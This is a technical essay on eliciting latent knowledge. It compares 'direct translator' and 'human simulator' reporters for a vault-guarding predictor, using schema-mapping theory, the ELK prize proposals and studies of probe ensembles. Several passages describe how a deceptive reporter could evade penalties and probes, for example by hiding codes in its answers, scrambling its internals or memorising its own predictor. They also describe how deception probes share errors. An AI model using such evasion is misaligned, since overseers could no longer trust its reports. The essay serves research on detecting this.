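In the first row, the network can split the total for each pair in any way. There are 2 ways to make 1, 6 to make 5, 10 to make 9, 6 to make 13 and 2 to make 17, which gives 2 × 6 × 10 × 6 × 2 = 1,440 combinations.

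In the second row, suppose the network reads 0 as k. It must then read every odd digit as k too low, and therefore every even digit as k too high. It cannot read 1 as less than 0, so k is either 0 or 1. If k is 1, the network reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and so on, which makes all ten digits wrong but still gives the right answer for every sum.

Adding the example 0+0 removes this shortcut, because the wrong reading gives 2 instead of 0. Labelling a single digit would also remove it. With only the five pairs in the first row, someone would have to label one digit from each pair.

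The count also depends on how the network is built. If it processed both images together, it could read 2+3 as 1+4 and still get the sum right, so even all 100 possible pairs would not determine the digits. Processing each image separately restricts the functions the network can learn, which does as much to exclude shortcuts as the labels do.

A reporter trained on overall verdicts could fail in the same way. If people only mark whether a plan is acceptable, the reporter may reach the right verdicts from false claims about the diamond and the camera.

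### When finitely many examples are enough

Alexe, ten Cate and colleagues studied the same question for database mappings in *Characterizing Schema Mappings via Data Examples* (2011). Each of their examples pairs a set of source facts with a set of target facts. An example may show that the target facts are a solution, are not a solution, or are a universal solution (ten Cate, *Schema Mappings and Data Examples*, 2013). A set of examples uniquely characterises a mapping within a class if the mapping fits all the examples and every other mapping in the class that fits them all is logically equivalent to it.

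One of ten Cate's cases is a rule that copies a two-place predicate. In the vault, it might be

```
Near(x, y)  →  Beside(x, y)
```

where `Near` is the only machine predicate and `Beside` the only human one. Whether examples can single out this rule depends on which other rules are allowed:

| Rules allowed | Universal examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| Local-as-view | One |
| Global-as-view | Three |
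| The general form | No finite number |

A local-as-view rule applies to one machine fact at a time, so an example with the source `Near(a, b)` and the universal solution `Beside(a, b)` determines what such rules do. Adding a rule for `Near(a, a)` would make no difference, since `Beside(a, a)` already satisfies anything that rule could require.

By similar reasoning, any local-as-view mapping without constants or target constraints needs at most one universal example for each machine predicate and each pattern of repeated values in it. This number is finite but can be large. If each of the 34 million units in the sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier were a one-place predicate, the mapping would need 34 million examples.

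A global-as-view rule can combine several machine facts, so an unwanted rule might derive `Beside(x, y)` without requiring `Near(x, y)`. Two more examples exclude this:

1. The source contains every possible `Near` fact about a, b and c except `Near(a, b)`.
2. The source contains every possible `Near` fact about a and c except `Near(a, a)`.

In both cases, the universal solution contains only the matching `Beside` facts. An unwanted rule about two different variables would apply to the first source, with a for x, b for y and c for every other variable, and add `Beside(a, b)`, which the universal solution lacks. The second source exposes rules that derive `Beside(x, x)` in the same way. The most informative examples thus include almost everything except the one fact that matters. For the diamond, this would be a scene in which everything looks normal but the diamond is gone, and people have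 trouble labelling such scenes.

Once the general form is allowed, no finite set of examples is enough. Let n be the largest number of objects in any example's source, and add this rule to the copying rule:

*If n + 1 objects are all near one another, then some n + 2 objects are all beside one another.*

The extra rule changes none of the examples. If no object in a source is near itself, the rule's left side needs n + 1 different objects, so it never applies to the examples. If an object is near itself, the copying rule puts it beside itself, and that one object can fill all n + 2 places on the right side. But the extra rule adds a requirement to the copying rule when a source has n + 1 different objects that are all near one another.

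Even when only global-as-view rules are allowed, finitely many examples can characterise some mappings and not others. Alexe and colleagues found an exact criterion, which depends on cycles in the left sides of the rules. For instance, no finite set of examples can fix this rule:

```
Near(z, z) ∧ Object(x)  →  Odd(x)
```

An additional rule could replace `Near(z, z)` with n + 1 objects that are all near one another, and again every example would stay the same.

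ten Cate and Dalmau (2020), in *Conjunctive Queries*, prove a similar result for queries. A modest number of positive and negative examples, polynomial in the size of the query, can characterise a conjunctive query exactly when it is equivalent to a c-acyclic one. This means that every cycle in its pattern of facts passes through a value that the query returns. An algorithm can also learn such a query efficiently by choosing its own examples and asking an oracle to label them.

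ten Cate and Dalmau had a practical case in mind. Google's search engine shows panels of facts for some searches, and a mixture of database queries, hand-written code and learned models decides when each panel appears. If a simple query captures this behaviour, a learner could recover it by running the existing system on chosen examples.

To apply any of these results to a network, we must assume that the right mapping belongs to the chosen class. If it does not, the examples may single out a wrong mapping with no sign of the error. The oracle must also be able to label any example the learner chooses, but people cannot tell whether the diamond is there when a thief has faked the footage.

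### Penalising the human simulator

A designer can also add a penalty to the training loss to choose among reporters that fit the examples. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might favour the direct translator, and look for a counterexample to each. They want a method that works in the worst case, so one possible counterexample is enough to rule out a penalty.

The first penalty is on complexity. Let s′ be the machine state, c the translation into human terms, and ω the predicted footage. The two reporters answer a question q as follows:

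- Direct translator: Answer(q, c(s′))
- Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

P is a person's expectations about states of the world s, and O(s) is the footage that s would produce. The simulator has to contain P and O, while the translator has to contain c. For a small predictor, c may well be simpler than P and O together. But P and O stay the same as the predictor gets larger, while c may keep growing. If it does, the simulator incurs the smaller penalty once the predictor passes some size.

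Penalising computation time looks more promising. To answer one question, the simulator has to work through a person's whole picture of the scene, whereas the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But if the training questions need little reasoning, the simulator takes a small, fixed amount of time, and looking things up in a predictor with 10¹³ variables could take longer. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether harder training questions would solve this. The questions would have to be hard for the simulator but not for the translator, and a scene containing an encrypted message, for example, might be hard for both.

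Another penalty targets reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, while the simulator needs the footage, which the predictor computes later. This penalty can fail when a robber first tampers with the camera and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor may compute whether the theft takes place only after it has computed that people will notice nothing. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can finish sooner than the translator.

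A penalty on reusability relies on the translator being tied to one predictor. The translator might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in another network. The simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with many predictors and could be penalised for this. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising a description of its own predictor and answering nonsense when attached to any other. It would have little to memorise if the predictor is large but easy to describe, like a simulation that applies the same physical laws to every atom.

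Finally, people could compare a reporter's answers across many situations. If the reporter describes tampering in one scene but not in an almost identical scene where the tampering is invisible, it is probably a simulator. But a more elaborate simulator might still pass every consistency check that people can apply. Christiano and colleagues admit that their argument here is weak, and that some consistency check might make honest answers the easiest option.

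### Proposals from the ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. Prizes went to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples published until then, but ARC found new counterexamples to those proposals too. The table lists the main ideas, including some that received only honourable mentions.

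| Proposal | How a bad reporter could get round it |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that change with the predictor's state | Use the state as a random seed to pick any story that fits the footage |
| Penalise reporters that are useful for predicting human beliefs | Scramble the simulator's internal workings |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with a task | Hide a code in the answers |
| Require similar machine states to get similar answers | Exploit predictors in which a small change, such as adding "not", changes everything |
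| Limit how many activations the reporter reads | Read the few that determine what people will believe |
| Compress the state so that it answers questions but does not reveal the footage | Use human beliefs to do the compression |
| Have the reporter edit the predictor to answer "what if" questions | Write the "what if" in a fixed place and simulate a person who is told about it |
| Train reporters for a series of ever larger predictors | Add a simulator when the predictor starts to work in a new way |

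The proposal about similar states starts from an example in which a thief repeatedly tries to put a picture in front of the camera. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, the picture goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator suddenly changes from "stolen" to "safe". But nearby machine states need not represent nearby situations. If a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, changing one word can reverse the meaning, and the direct translator's answers then have to change suddenly too.

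Several entrants suggested stopping a reporter from hiding a code in its answers by removing variations in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter could still hide a code in its answers about details that the footage does not settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers can avoid obviously irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant details unsettled. The Alignment Research Center treats this as a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so this objection does not rule out the proposal where the assumption is false.

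Training reporters for a series of growing predictors reflects a common hope that small updates can keep an initially honest system honest. This approach could fail if the predictor starts to work in a new way, for example by tracking whole moving shapes instead of single cells. The translator would then need a new part all at once, and it may be easier to add a simulator for the new cases. If that happened, the reporter would be honest about some kinds of knowledge and not others.

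Each of these counterexamples shows that a proposal relies on an assumption about the predictor or the world. It doesn't show that the proposal would fail in practice, but identifying the assumption is useful because people can then look for evidence about it.

Another response is to stop relying on answers alone. People could train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study how the network works, so that it learns to look at the network's structure, though it would also learn any systematic mistakes the experts make. People could also follow the predictor through its training and record when each internal variable first appears and what the training data contained then. Two variables that play the same role in the finished network may have different histories. Interventions on the network, covered in a later section, provide further evidence.

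One proposal in *ELK Thought Dump* is that a correct translation gives the answers a person should believe after updating their own probabilities on a complete record of the predictor's computation. This is a definite standard, but to apply it, the person must already know how the record relates to the world, including worlds that work in ways nobody has thought of, so part of the translation problem has to be solved first.

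### Automatic translation from easy cases

Some researchers have tried to show that no automatic method can get from easy cases to hard ones with a guarantee. They imagine a method that receives correct answers for a limited set of easy cases, together with a predictor whose activations contain the relevant information. It returns a reporter with two properties:

- **Safety:** the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
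- **Generalisation:** it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Every new "yes" from such a method would be correct, so people could add those cases to the easy set, train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and run the method again. If they could always find a suitable predictor, they could repeat this until the easy set included every case, producing a perfect reporter from a few simple examples.

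The researchers suspect that no such method exists, but they have not proved it. Their reason is that extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people want from it. Suppose a machine replaces something with its mirror image, down to the molecules. A diamond's owner would have no reason to complain, but a mirrored dog would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. Examples of healthy dogs and diamonds in vaults would not seem to show this difference.

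Among other objections, critics argue that repeating a method cannot create information, so anything the last round finds was already implicit in the original examples and the new sensor data. The researchers accept this but reply that the examples might contain more information than they appear to, and that the rounds might only be steps in a long calculation.

Another objection is that a method can satisfy the generalisation requirement without learning more about the concept in question. Suppose the task is to decide whether an essay is about astrology. In each round, the method might learn only to ignore one more blank space at the end of the essay. It would always gain new cases but never learn anything more about astrology. A useful guarantee would have to cover a certain share of the remaining cases.

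The safety requirement is also unrealistic, because every learned reporter is sometimes wrong. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of no errors would be 37 per cent after 100 rounds and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Using several reporters and accepting only the answers they all agree on would help if their errors were independent, but reporters trained on the same examples may well make the same mistakes.

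The process could also stop early without harm. Some questions have no clear answer, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault after someone has taken it apart and reassembled it atom by atom. A reporter could call these cases ambiguous, and a planner could choose plans that get a clear "yes". This seems the most practical reply, but the reporter would still have to recognise when a case is too strange. The mirrored dog shows that whether a case is too strange can depend on the concept.

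The simplest objection, which doesn't involve repetition, compares two settings. All the easy cases have the same labels in both, and the reporter receives the same information, but the correct answer to some hard case is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A reporter that never gives a false "yes" must not answer "yes" to that case in either setting. The researchers reply that this argument would also rule out ordinary machine learning, but ordinary machine learning has no guarantee against error. A reporter with such a guarantee may answer "yes" only when every translation still compatible with the evidence gives "yes", which is the approach the next section examines.

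## Answering when several translations remain possible

Someone who cannot tell which translation is right can keep every candidate that fits the evidence and accept only the answers they all share. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, call this the unanimity principle. Let C be the set of mappings, within some chosen family, that reproduce every labelled example. The certain answers over C are

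certain(q, I, C) = ⋂ { certain_M(q, I) : M ∈ C }

where certain_M(q, I) is the set of certain answers under the mapping M alone. If the family contains the true mapping and the labels are correct, C contains the true mapping too, so every shared answer holds under it. No other rule with this guarantee can answer more questions. When two candidates disagree, either could be the true one, so any definite answer might be wrong.

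### Three candidates and two questions

Suppose the vault predictor tracks two patterns of reflected light, s7 and s8. Every diamond that people have labelled showed both patterns, and nothing else they labelled showed either. A new machine state contains

```
At(b1, r9)    Sig(b1, s7)
At(b3, r9)    Sig(b3, s8)
```

People are sure that anything in region 9 is in the vault, but three candidates for "diamond" fit their labels:

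| What makes x a diamond | Diamonds found | Is there a diamond in the vault? | Is b1 a diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Sig(x, s7)` | b1 | Yes | Yes |
| `Sig(x, s8)` | b3 | Yes | Open |
| Either pattern | b1 and b3 | Yes | Yes |

The question "Is there a diamond in the vault?" has the certain answer "yes", even though the candidates differ on which object it is. "Is b1 a diamond?" has no certain answer, because only two of the three candidates give "yes". That majority is weak evidence because it depends on how the candidates are listed. If someone listed the second candidate as ten versions that differ only for objects outside the vault, the majority would change while the machine state stayed the same.

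A fourth candidate requires both patterns. It fits the labels as well as the others, but its answer for this machine state is "no diamond", so neither question has a certain answer. Adding a lookup table that matches only the labelled objects would leave every question about a new object without a certain answer. If the family contained every possible function, the rule would never give an answer for an unlabelled state, because half of the functions that fit the labels would give one answer and half would give the other.

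People therefore have to exclude some candidates in advance, and they may exclude the right one. If a diamond needs both patterns and someone has excluded that candidate as too elaborate, the remaining three all give the same false answer. People should also exclude any candidate whose chase fails, because every answer is trivially certain under it.

To translate English questions into database queries, Khani and colleagues limited the possible mappings by assuming that each word or pair of words contributes the same symbols wherever it occurs. Given translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", every consistent mapping then gives the same translation of "area of Ohio". Its symbols are those of the second and third translations minus those of the first. They trained their system on 600 questions about US geography and tested it on 280 more. It made no mistakes and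 gave a complete translation for 59 per cent of the test questions. The best system at the time got 91 per cent right, but without a guarantee of correctness. The assumption about words does not strictly hold for real questions, so the theorem does not explain why their system made no mistakes.

If some labels may be wrong, C has to include mappings that contradict a few of them. Khani and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if there is a known limit on the number of mistakes, but C becomes larger, so the system answers fewer questions.

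They also found a way to avoid checking every candidate. If the mappings may use any non-negative numbers, C is convex, and comparing two suitably random members is enough. Whenever any candidates disagree about an input, these two give different outputs with probability 1, because the outputs are lists of real numbers, which almost never match by chance. Two probes that output only "yes" or "no" can easily match by chance, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

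### Giving each mapping a probability

Unanimity gives an absurd candidate the same veto as a plausible one. Dong, Halevy and Yu, in *Data Integration with Uncertainty*, instead give each candidate a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In their example, a table lists people's current, permanent and email addresses, and someone asks for mailing addresses. Nobody knows which column to use:

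| Column | Probability | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current address | 0.5 | Mountain View | Sunnyvale |
| Permanent address | 0.4 | Sunnyvale | Sunnyvale |
| Email address | 0.1 | alice@ | bob@ |

Under by-table semantics, one column is right for everyone. Sunnyvale is an answer if that column is the current or the permanent address, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Under by-tuple semantics, the right column may differ from row to row, and the choices are independent. Alice's row gives Sunnyvale with probability 0.4 and Bob's with probability 0.9, so at least one of them does with probability

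1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.9) = 0.94.

The difference can be larger in the vault. This example treats each object as a row and gives the three candidates in the earlier table probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the same candidate is right for every object, the vault contains a diamond with probability 1. If the right candidate is instead drawn independently for each object, b1 is a diamond with probability 0.7 and b3 with probability 0.5, so the probability that at least one is a diamond falls to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

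By-table semantics suits a network that represents diamonds the same way everywhere. By-tuple semantics suits a network whose code for diamonds varies with context. Two cut stones would probably share a code, though, so the mappings chosen for them would not be independent. Dong and colleagues also consider mappings that depend on a property of the row, which could cover this case.

By-table answers can be computed by answering the query under each candidate and adding up the probabilities of the candidates that give each answer. This takes polynomial time in the size of the data and the mapping, even with general rules like those in the vault. By-tuple answers are harder because 3 candidates and 20 rows already allow about 3.5 billion combinations. Dong and colleagues prove that finding the probability of even one by-tuple answer is #P-complete in the size of the data, which means it is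 as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. Polynomial time is enough to list the possible answers without their probabilities, or to find the probabilities when the query uses just one table with an uncertain mapping, as the query about mailing addresses does.

With two uncertain tables, shortcuts can give badly wrong answers. Suppose a second table lists Mountain View and Sunnyvale as high-tech cities, each with probability 0.8. Multiplying and adding the separate probabilities gives a probability of 1.152 that somebody lives in a high-tech city, which is impossible. The correct figure is 0.864. The shortcut double-counts the cases in which both cities qualify.

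In *Aggregate Query Answering under Uncertain Schema Mappings*, Gal, Martinez and colleagues extend both semantics to questions such as "How many?" The answer can be a range, a distribution or an expected value. The expected number of diamonds in the vault is 1.2 under either semantics, but the range is 1 to 2 under the by-table semantics and 0 to 2 under the by-tuple semantics, with a 15 per cent chance of 0. Someone guarding the vault would learn more from the range than from the expected value.

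All of this depends on good probabilities. Dong and colleagues warn that the scores from matching software are meant for ranking candidates and are not true probabilities. A reporter's training labels can't supply them either, because two candidates that fit every label equally well keep the relative probability they had before anyone looked at the labels. For example, if the human simulator starts out twice as probable as the direct translator, it is still twice as probable after a million ordinary examples.

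### When the machine facts are uncertain too

The predictor's own facts may also have probabilities. In *Probabilistic data exchange* (2010), Fagin, Kimelfeld and Kolaitis start from a probability distribution over sets of source facts. A distribution over sets of target facts is a probabilistic solution if it can be paired with the source distribution so that, with probability 1, each target set is a solution for its source set. If each target set is also a universal solution for its source set, the distribution is a universal probabilistic solution.

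Suppose the predictor gives a 60 per cent chance that b1 shows pattern s7, and the rule is `Sig(x, s7) → Diamond(x)`. Chasing each possible machine state separately gives a target containing `Diamond(b1)` with probability 0.6 and a target without it with probability 0.4. The translation therefore keeps the uncertainty that would be lost if `Diamond(b1)` were stated as a plain fact. The framework also allows the mapping itself to be uncertain. If the rule has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, and the alternative yields no diamonds, `Diamond(b1)` follows with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. According to *Probabilistic Data Integration and Data Exchange* (Predoiu, 2010), this framework generalises by-table semantics.

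Even a very improbable machine state can rule out a probabilistic solution, because one exists only if every source with a non-zero probability has an ordinary solution. Suppose people insist that there is only one diamond, and the predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance that both b1 and b3 show s7. That possibility has no solution, so the whole distribution has none. A practical system would have to set such cases aside and report how probable they were.

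### Warning about distinctions people lack

Candidates can also differ about the human side of the mapping. The owners of the jade know what they mean by "jade", but they might later split the word in more than one way. A proposal from the discussion of ELK uses this to decide when a reporter should warn people that an answer leaves out something they have no concept for:

1. List the ways people might refine their vocabulary, perhaps weighted by how likely they are to do so.
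2. Evaluate each candidate answer under every refinement.
3. If its truth value varies little, give the answer as usual.
4. If it varies a lot, give the best answer in the present vocabulary, with a warning that it glosses over details beyond the person's understanding.

For a yes-or-no answer, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the total weight of the refinements that make the answer true. Suppose "jade" might come to mean only jadeite (weight 0.4), only nephrite (0.4) or either (0.2). If the plan turns the jadeite into nephrite, "The jade is still in the vault" has p = 0.6 and a variance of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. The reporter would answer "yes" and add a warning.

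However, the variance is also 0.24 if the plan leaves the stone alone, because jadeite fits two of the refinements with the same total weight. So the warning shows that the word is ambiguous, but not whether the plan will change the stone. One could fix this by comparing the answers before and after the plan under each refinement, since only the conversion changes any of them.

The bad candidate is a problem for this procedure too. With enough contrived refinements, almost every answer varies, so someone has to decide which distinctions are relevant. The reporter must also be able to represent distinctions that its users cannot. One suggestion in the proposal is to train it on answers from interpretability experts who pretend to be answering people with a coarser vocabulary, such as people from 1763.

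The proposal explains why it is dangerous to let the reporter predict how people would refine their words and answer in the improved vocabulary. Suppose people want to protect a bottle of moonshine but do not yet distinguish moonshine from water, so they call it a "bottle of water". A robber swaps it for a bottle of H₂O. A reporter using the refined vocabulary says that there is a bottle of water in the vault. This is true in the new sense of the word, but the owners will wrongly conclude that their bottle is safe.

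Warnings also have a drawback, because more answers may trigger them as a predictor moves further beyond human science. People could trust the predictor anyway, which would mean giving up oversight, or they could reject every plan that triggers a warning, which might leave the system no more capable than human experts. Warnings would still be useful if they were rare enough for people to investigate each one and perhaps learn the missing concept.

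### Ensembles of probes

With a real network, the easiest way to approximate the cautious rule is to train several probes and see whether they agree. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models in a class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. Members of the set can still disagree about individual cases. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that researchers can list the whole set for some simple models, such as certain decision trees, but can only search for or sample members for neural networks. For example, they may change the random seed or resample the training data.

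An ensemble is therefore a small sample of C, and training may favour the same part of C every time. Five reporters trained from different seeds could all be human simulators, and would then agree that the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks good.

Probes can also read different parts of the network. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which studies how to detect sabotage and deception, fits a separate linear probe at each of six layers, from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model. Some layers are better sources of candidates than others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that early-layer probes mostly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Such a probe gets negated statements backwards, so under a unanimity rule it would keep an otherwise good ensemble from answering on them.

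Requiring all probes to agree is also the wrong rule when each is built to detect something different. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared about 2,000 deception probes and concluded that organisations should build probes for particular threats instead of looking for a universal one. A probe for one kind of deception isn't expected to flag the others, so a flag from any one probe deserves attention.

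In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) replace the single probe with a probability distribution over classifiers. This separates the probe's uncertainty, which may come from having too few examples, from the fuzziness of the concept in the network. For the vault, uncertainty in the probe would be a reason to collect more labels, while fuzziness might mean that the network has no sharp concept of a diamond.

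### When probes make the same mistakes

Agreement is good evidence only if the probes seldom make the same mistakes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two probes accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one probe accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.5 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, this rises to about 2.3 per cent.

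That is the average correlation that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured for one common type of linear probe. They tested 15 open-weight language models on five datasets, with each pair of probes reading two different models as they processed the same claims. They compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, adjusted so that both said "yes" equally often:

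| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. Disagreement exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors. Probes that read the same network would probably share even more errors, since they would also share the network's own.

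The obvious ways to make probes more independent helped little. Training the two probes on separate halves of the data slightly reduced the error correlation for one type of probe and left false agreement unchanged for both. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for the type in the table, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. For the other type, false agreement was slightly higher across families. Using more accurate models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate pairs gave the same wrong answer more often.

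Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", so that exactly one is true. If both probes accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, this caught only 5 to 39 per cent of the probes' shared errors. Often both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent. A consistency check alone cannot detect this kind of error, as with the swapped dictionary.

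A probe's confidence can also help identify false claims. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less confident probe was to its decision threshold. Of the tenth closest to the threshold, 23 per cent were false, compared with 10 per cent of all the claims both probes accepted. People with limited time could check those first, although errors that both probes make confidently would come last.

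## Testing translations inside neural networks

Several probes can make the same mistake, so people also need ways to test a single translation. These range from counting correct answers to changing a network's internal state and checking how its output changes. Each test addresses a different part of the three questions from the opening section: whether an answer follows from the mapping, whether the mapping is right, and whether the machine state is true of the world.

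| Test | What it compares | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out cases | Answers with known facts | Whether the mapping and the machine state are both right |
| Controls | The probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a meaningless substitute | Whether the mapping reads the network or does the work itself |
| Logical consistency | Answers to related questions | Whether the answers can all follow from one mapping |
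| Transfer | Accuracy on familiar and new kinds of input | Whether the mapping is right beyond its training cases |
| Intervention | The output after an internal change with the output the mapping predicts | Whether the mapping is right about what the network uses |

A probe is a fixed function of the activations, so its answer always follows from its mapping. A tool that writes free text may give answers that do not follow from its mapping, because it can add details that the activations do not determine.

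### Accuracy and what the probe contributes

Researchers usually train a probe on some labelled examples and measure its accuracy on others that they held back. A correct answer is evidence that the network represents the fact and that the probe can read it. When the answer is wrong, the probe may have misread an accurate state in the network or correctly read a mistaken one, and the test doesn't show which.

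Suppose a diamond probe makes no errors on 300 held-out scenes. Its error rate on such scenes is probably below 1 per cent, because a probe with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. But if a thief fakes the footage in one scene in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 scenes has faked footage. In that case, the perfect score would be no evidence about scenes where the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers.

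A probe can fit its training labels even if the network doesn't represent the concept. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a linear probe on 4,096 activations can fit any yes-or-no labels for 4,097 examples, unless the examples line up in a special way. It can still fit half of all possible labellings of 8,194 examples. Testing the probe on held-out examples exposes this kind of memorisation, but not a probe that works out the concept from information the network merely passed on from its input.

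To detect this, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first part of the network, f1, with a random function and training a new probe g′ on the result. If no simple g′ gives the same readings as the original probe, the network has probably computed part of what the original probe reads. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) keeps the network and randomises the labels instead. Each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If a probe scored 97 per cent on the real labels and 93 per cent on the arbitrary ones, most of its success could come from its own ability to learn.

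A network's input may already contain the full state of the system being modelled, so finding that state in the activations does not show that the network computed it. Li and colleagues give an example based on a theorem by Floris Takens. Suppose n numbers describe the full state of a physical system, and an instrument records one number at each moment. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. For a system with three variables, that means seven readings. If a network learns to predict the next reading from these seven, its activations may contain the full state only because the input did.

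### Consistency and new kinds of input

A consistency test needs no labels. It checks whether the probabilities a probe gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1. A probe that always answers 0.5 would pass, so the test should also require confident answers. A probe that answered "yes" or "no" at random would be consistent on half of all pairs, so it would pass 20 pairs in a row only about once in a million attempts.

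Systematic errors are harder to catch. A probe that reads the guard's beliefs will always pass the consistency test if the guard never believes both a statement and its negation. Testing more logical relations between the questions doesn't help when the wrong mapping is itself coherent, as the human simulator may be. Consistency is therefore necessary, but a wrong mapping can easily achieve it, as Gorbett and colleagues found with their pairs of opposite claims.

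Transfer tests are stronger if rival translations give different answers on the new inputs. Negated sentences are useful for testing truth probes because they reveal which probes only detect affirmative wording. For the vault, the most useful inputs would be staged thefts in which the footage looks normal but the testers know that the diamond is gone.

However, a drop in accuracy on new inputs can have more than one cause. Feng and colleagues' probes did much worse on Spanish stories than on template passages. The probes may have stopped matching how the network encodes facts, or the network may have kept track of fewer facts in Spanish. Checking whether the network itself can answer questions about the same stories would help separate these explanations.

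People cannot test every possible input. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, treat this as a problem of checking a diagram. They call a function interpretable to a person if two routes through the diagram always give the same result. On one route, the function computes an output, and a translation puts it into human terms. On the other, the translation puts the input into human terms, and the person works out the answer. In their example, the features of a digit translate to "not one" and "not red", the function outputs 1, and 1 translates to "even". Someone who knows that the digit is 0 or 1 can also get "even" from "not one".

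Agreement on a sample does not guarantee agreement on the next input. Even a 10-by-10 image of black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check individually. Barbiero and colleagues prove that checking becomes more manageable if a smaller set of concepts contains everything relevant to the answer and the translation preserves those concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, have only 1,024 combinations. But someone still has to establish that nothing outside those ten concepts affects the answer.

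### Changing what the network represents

A probe can accurately read information from a network's activations even if the rest of the network doesn't use that information. Li and colleagues describe a case in which one part of the activations contains an accurate world model, but the network computes its output from a separate part. Measuring the probe's accuracy on held-out data would not reveal this, but changing the first part and seeing no effect on the output would.

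The sentiment neuron is a classic example of such an experiment. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They then fixed the neuron's value while the network wrote reviews. Human judges rated the reviews negative when the value was 0 and positive when it was 1. Li and colleagues mention that later work cast doubt on the neuron's role in prediction, but they consider the results of that work unclear.

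The neuron doesn't determine the next character, so it explains only part of the output. Li and colleagues call a world model M causally complete if it determines the whole output, which means that some function φ2 satisfies

φ2 ∘ g = f2.

Here g reads M off the activations, and f2 is the rest of the network. If a model is causally complete, people can replace the whole calculation after that point with a calculation on M. Li and colleagues think this may be possible for networks trained on artificial tasks such as modular addition, but not for a system like ChatGPT. For ordinary networks they use a weaker condition,

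φ2 ∘ g = h ∘ f2,

where h extracts one aspect of the output, such as the sentiment of the text. The aspect must vary from input to input, or the condition would be trivial.

A small invented network shows how these conditions work. Two cases hold x and y diamonds, and a tray holds z glass copies. A diamond weighs 2 grams and a copy weighs 1 gram. The network has to predict the total weight. The proposed explanation is a two-step algorithm: add the diamonds to get S = x + y, then compute the weight as 2S + z. The network has three hidden units:

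- p = x + y + z
- q = x + y − z
- c = x + y

The network's output is (3p + q)/2, which equals 2S + z because S = (p + q)/2 and z = (p − q)/2. A probe that reads S from c has perfect accuracy, but the output doesn't use c. The network does use S, but through p and q.

The base input has x = 1, y = 2 and z = 4, so S = 3 and the weight is 10 grams. A second input has x = 3, y = 5 and z = 0, so S = 8. An interchange intervention runs the network on the base input but replaces one quantity with its value from the second input. With S = 8 from the second input and z = 4 from the base input, the algorithm predicts 20 grams.

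| Change to the network | Output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Set c to 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Set p to 8, its value for the other input | 11.5 | 20 |
| Set S to 8 and keep z at 4, so p = 12 and q = 4 | 20 | 20 |

S and z together are causally complete for this network, but S alone is not. For the weaker condition, z alone can be enough. For example, whether the weight is an odd number of grams depends only on whether z is odd.

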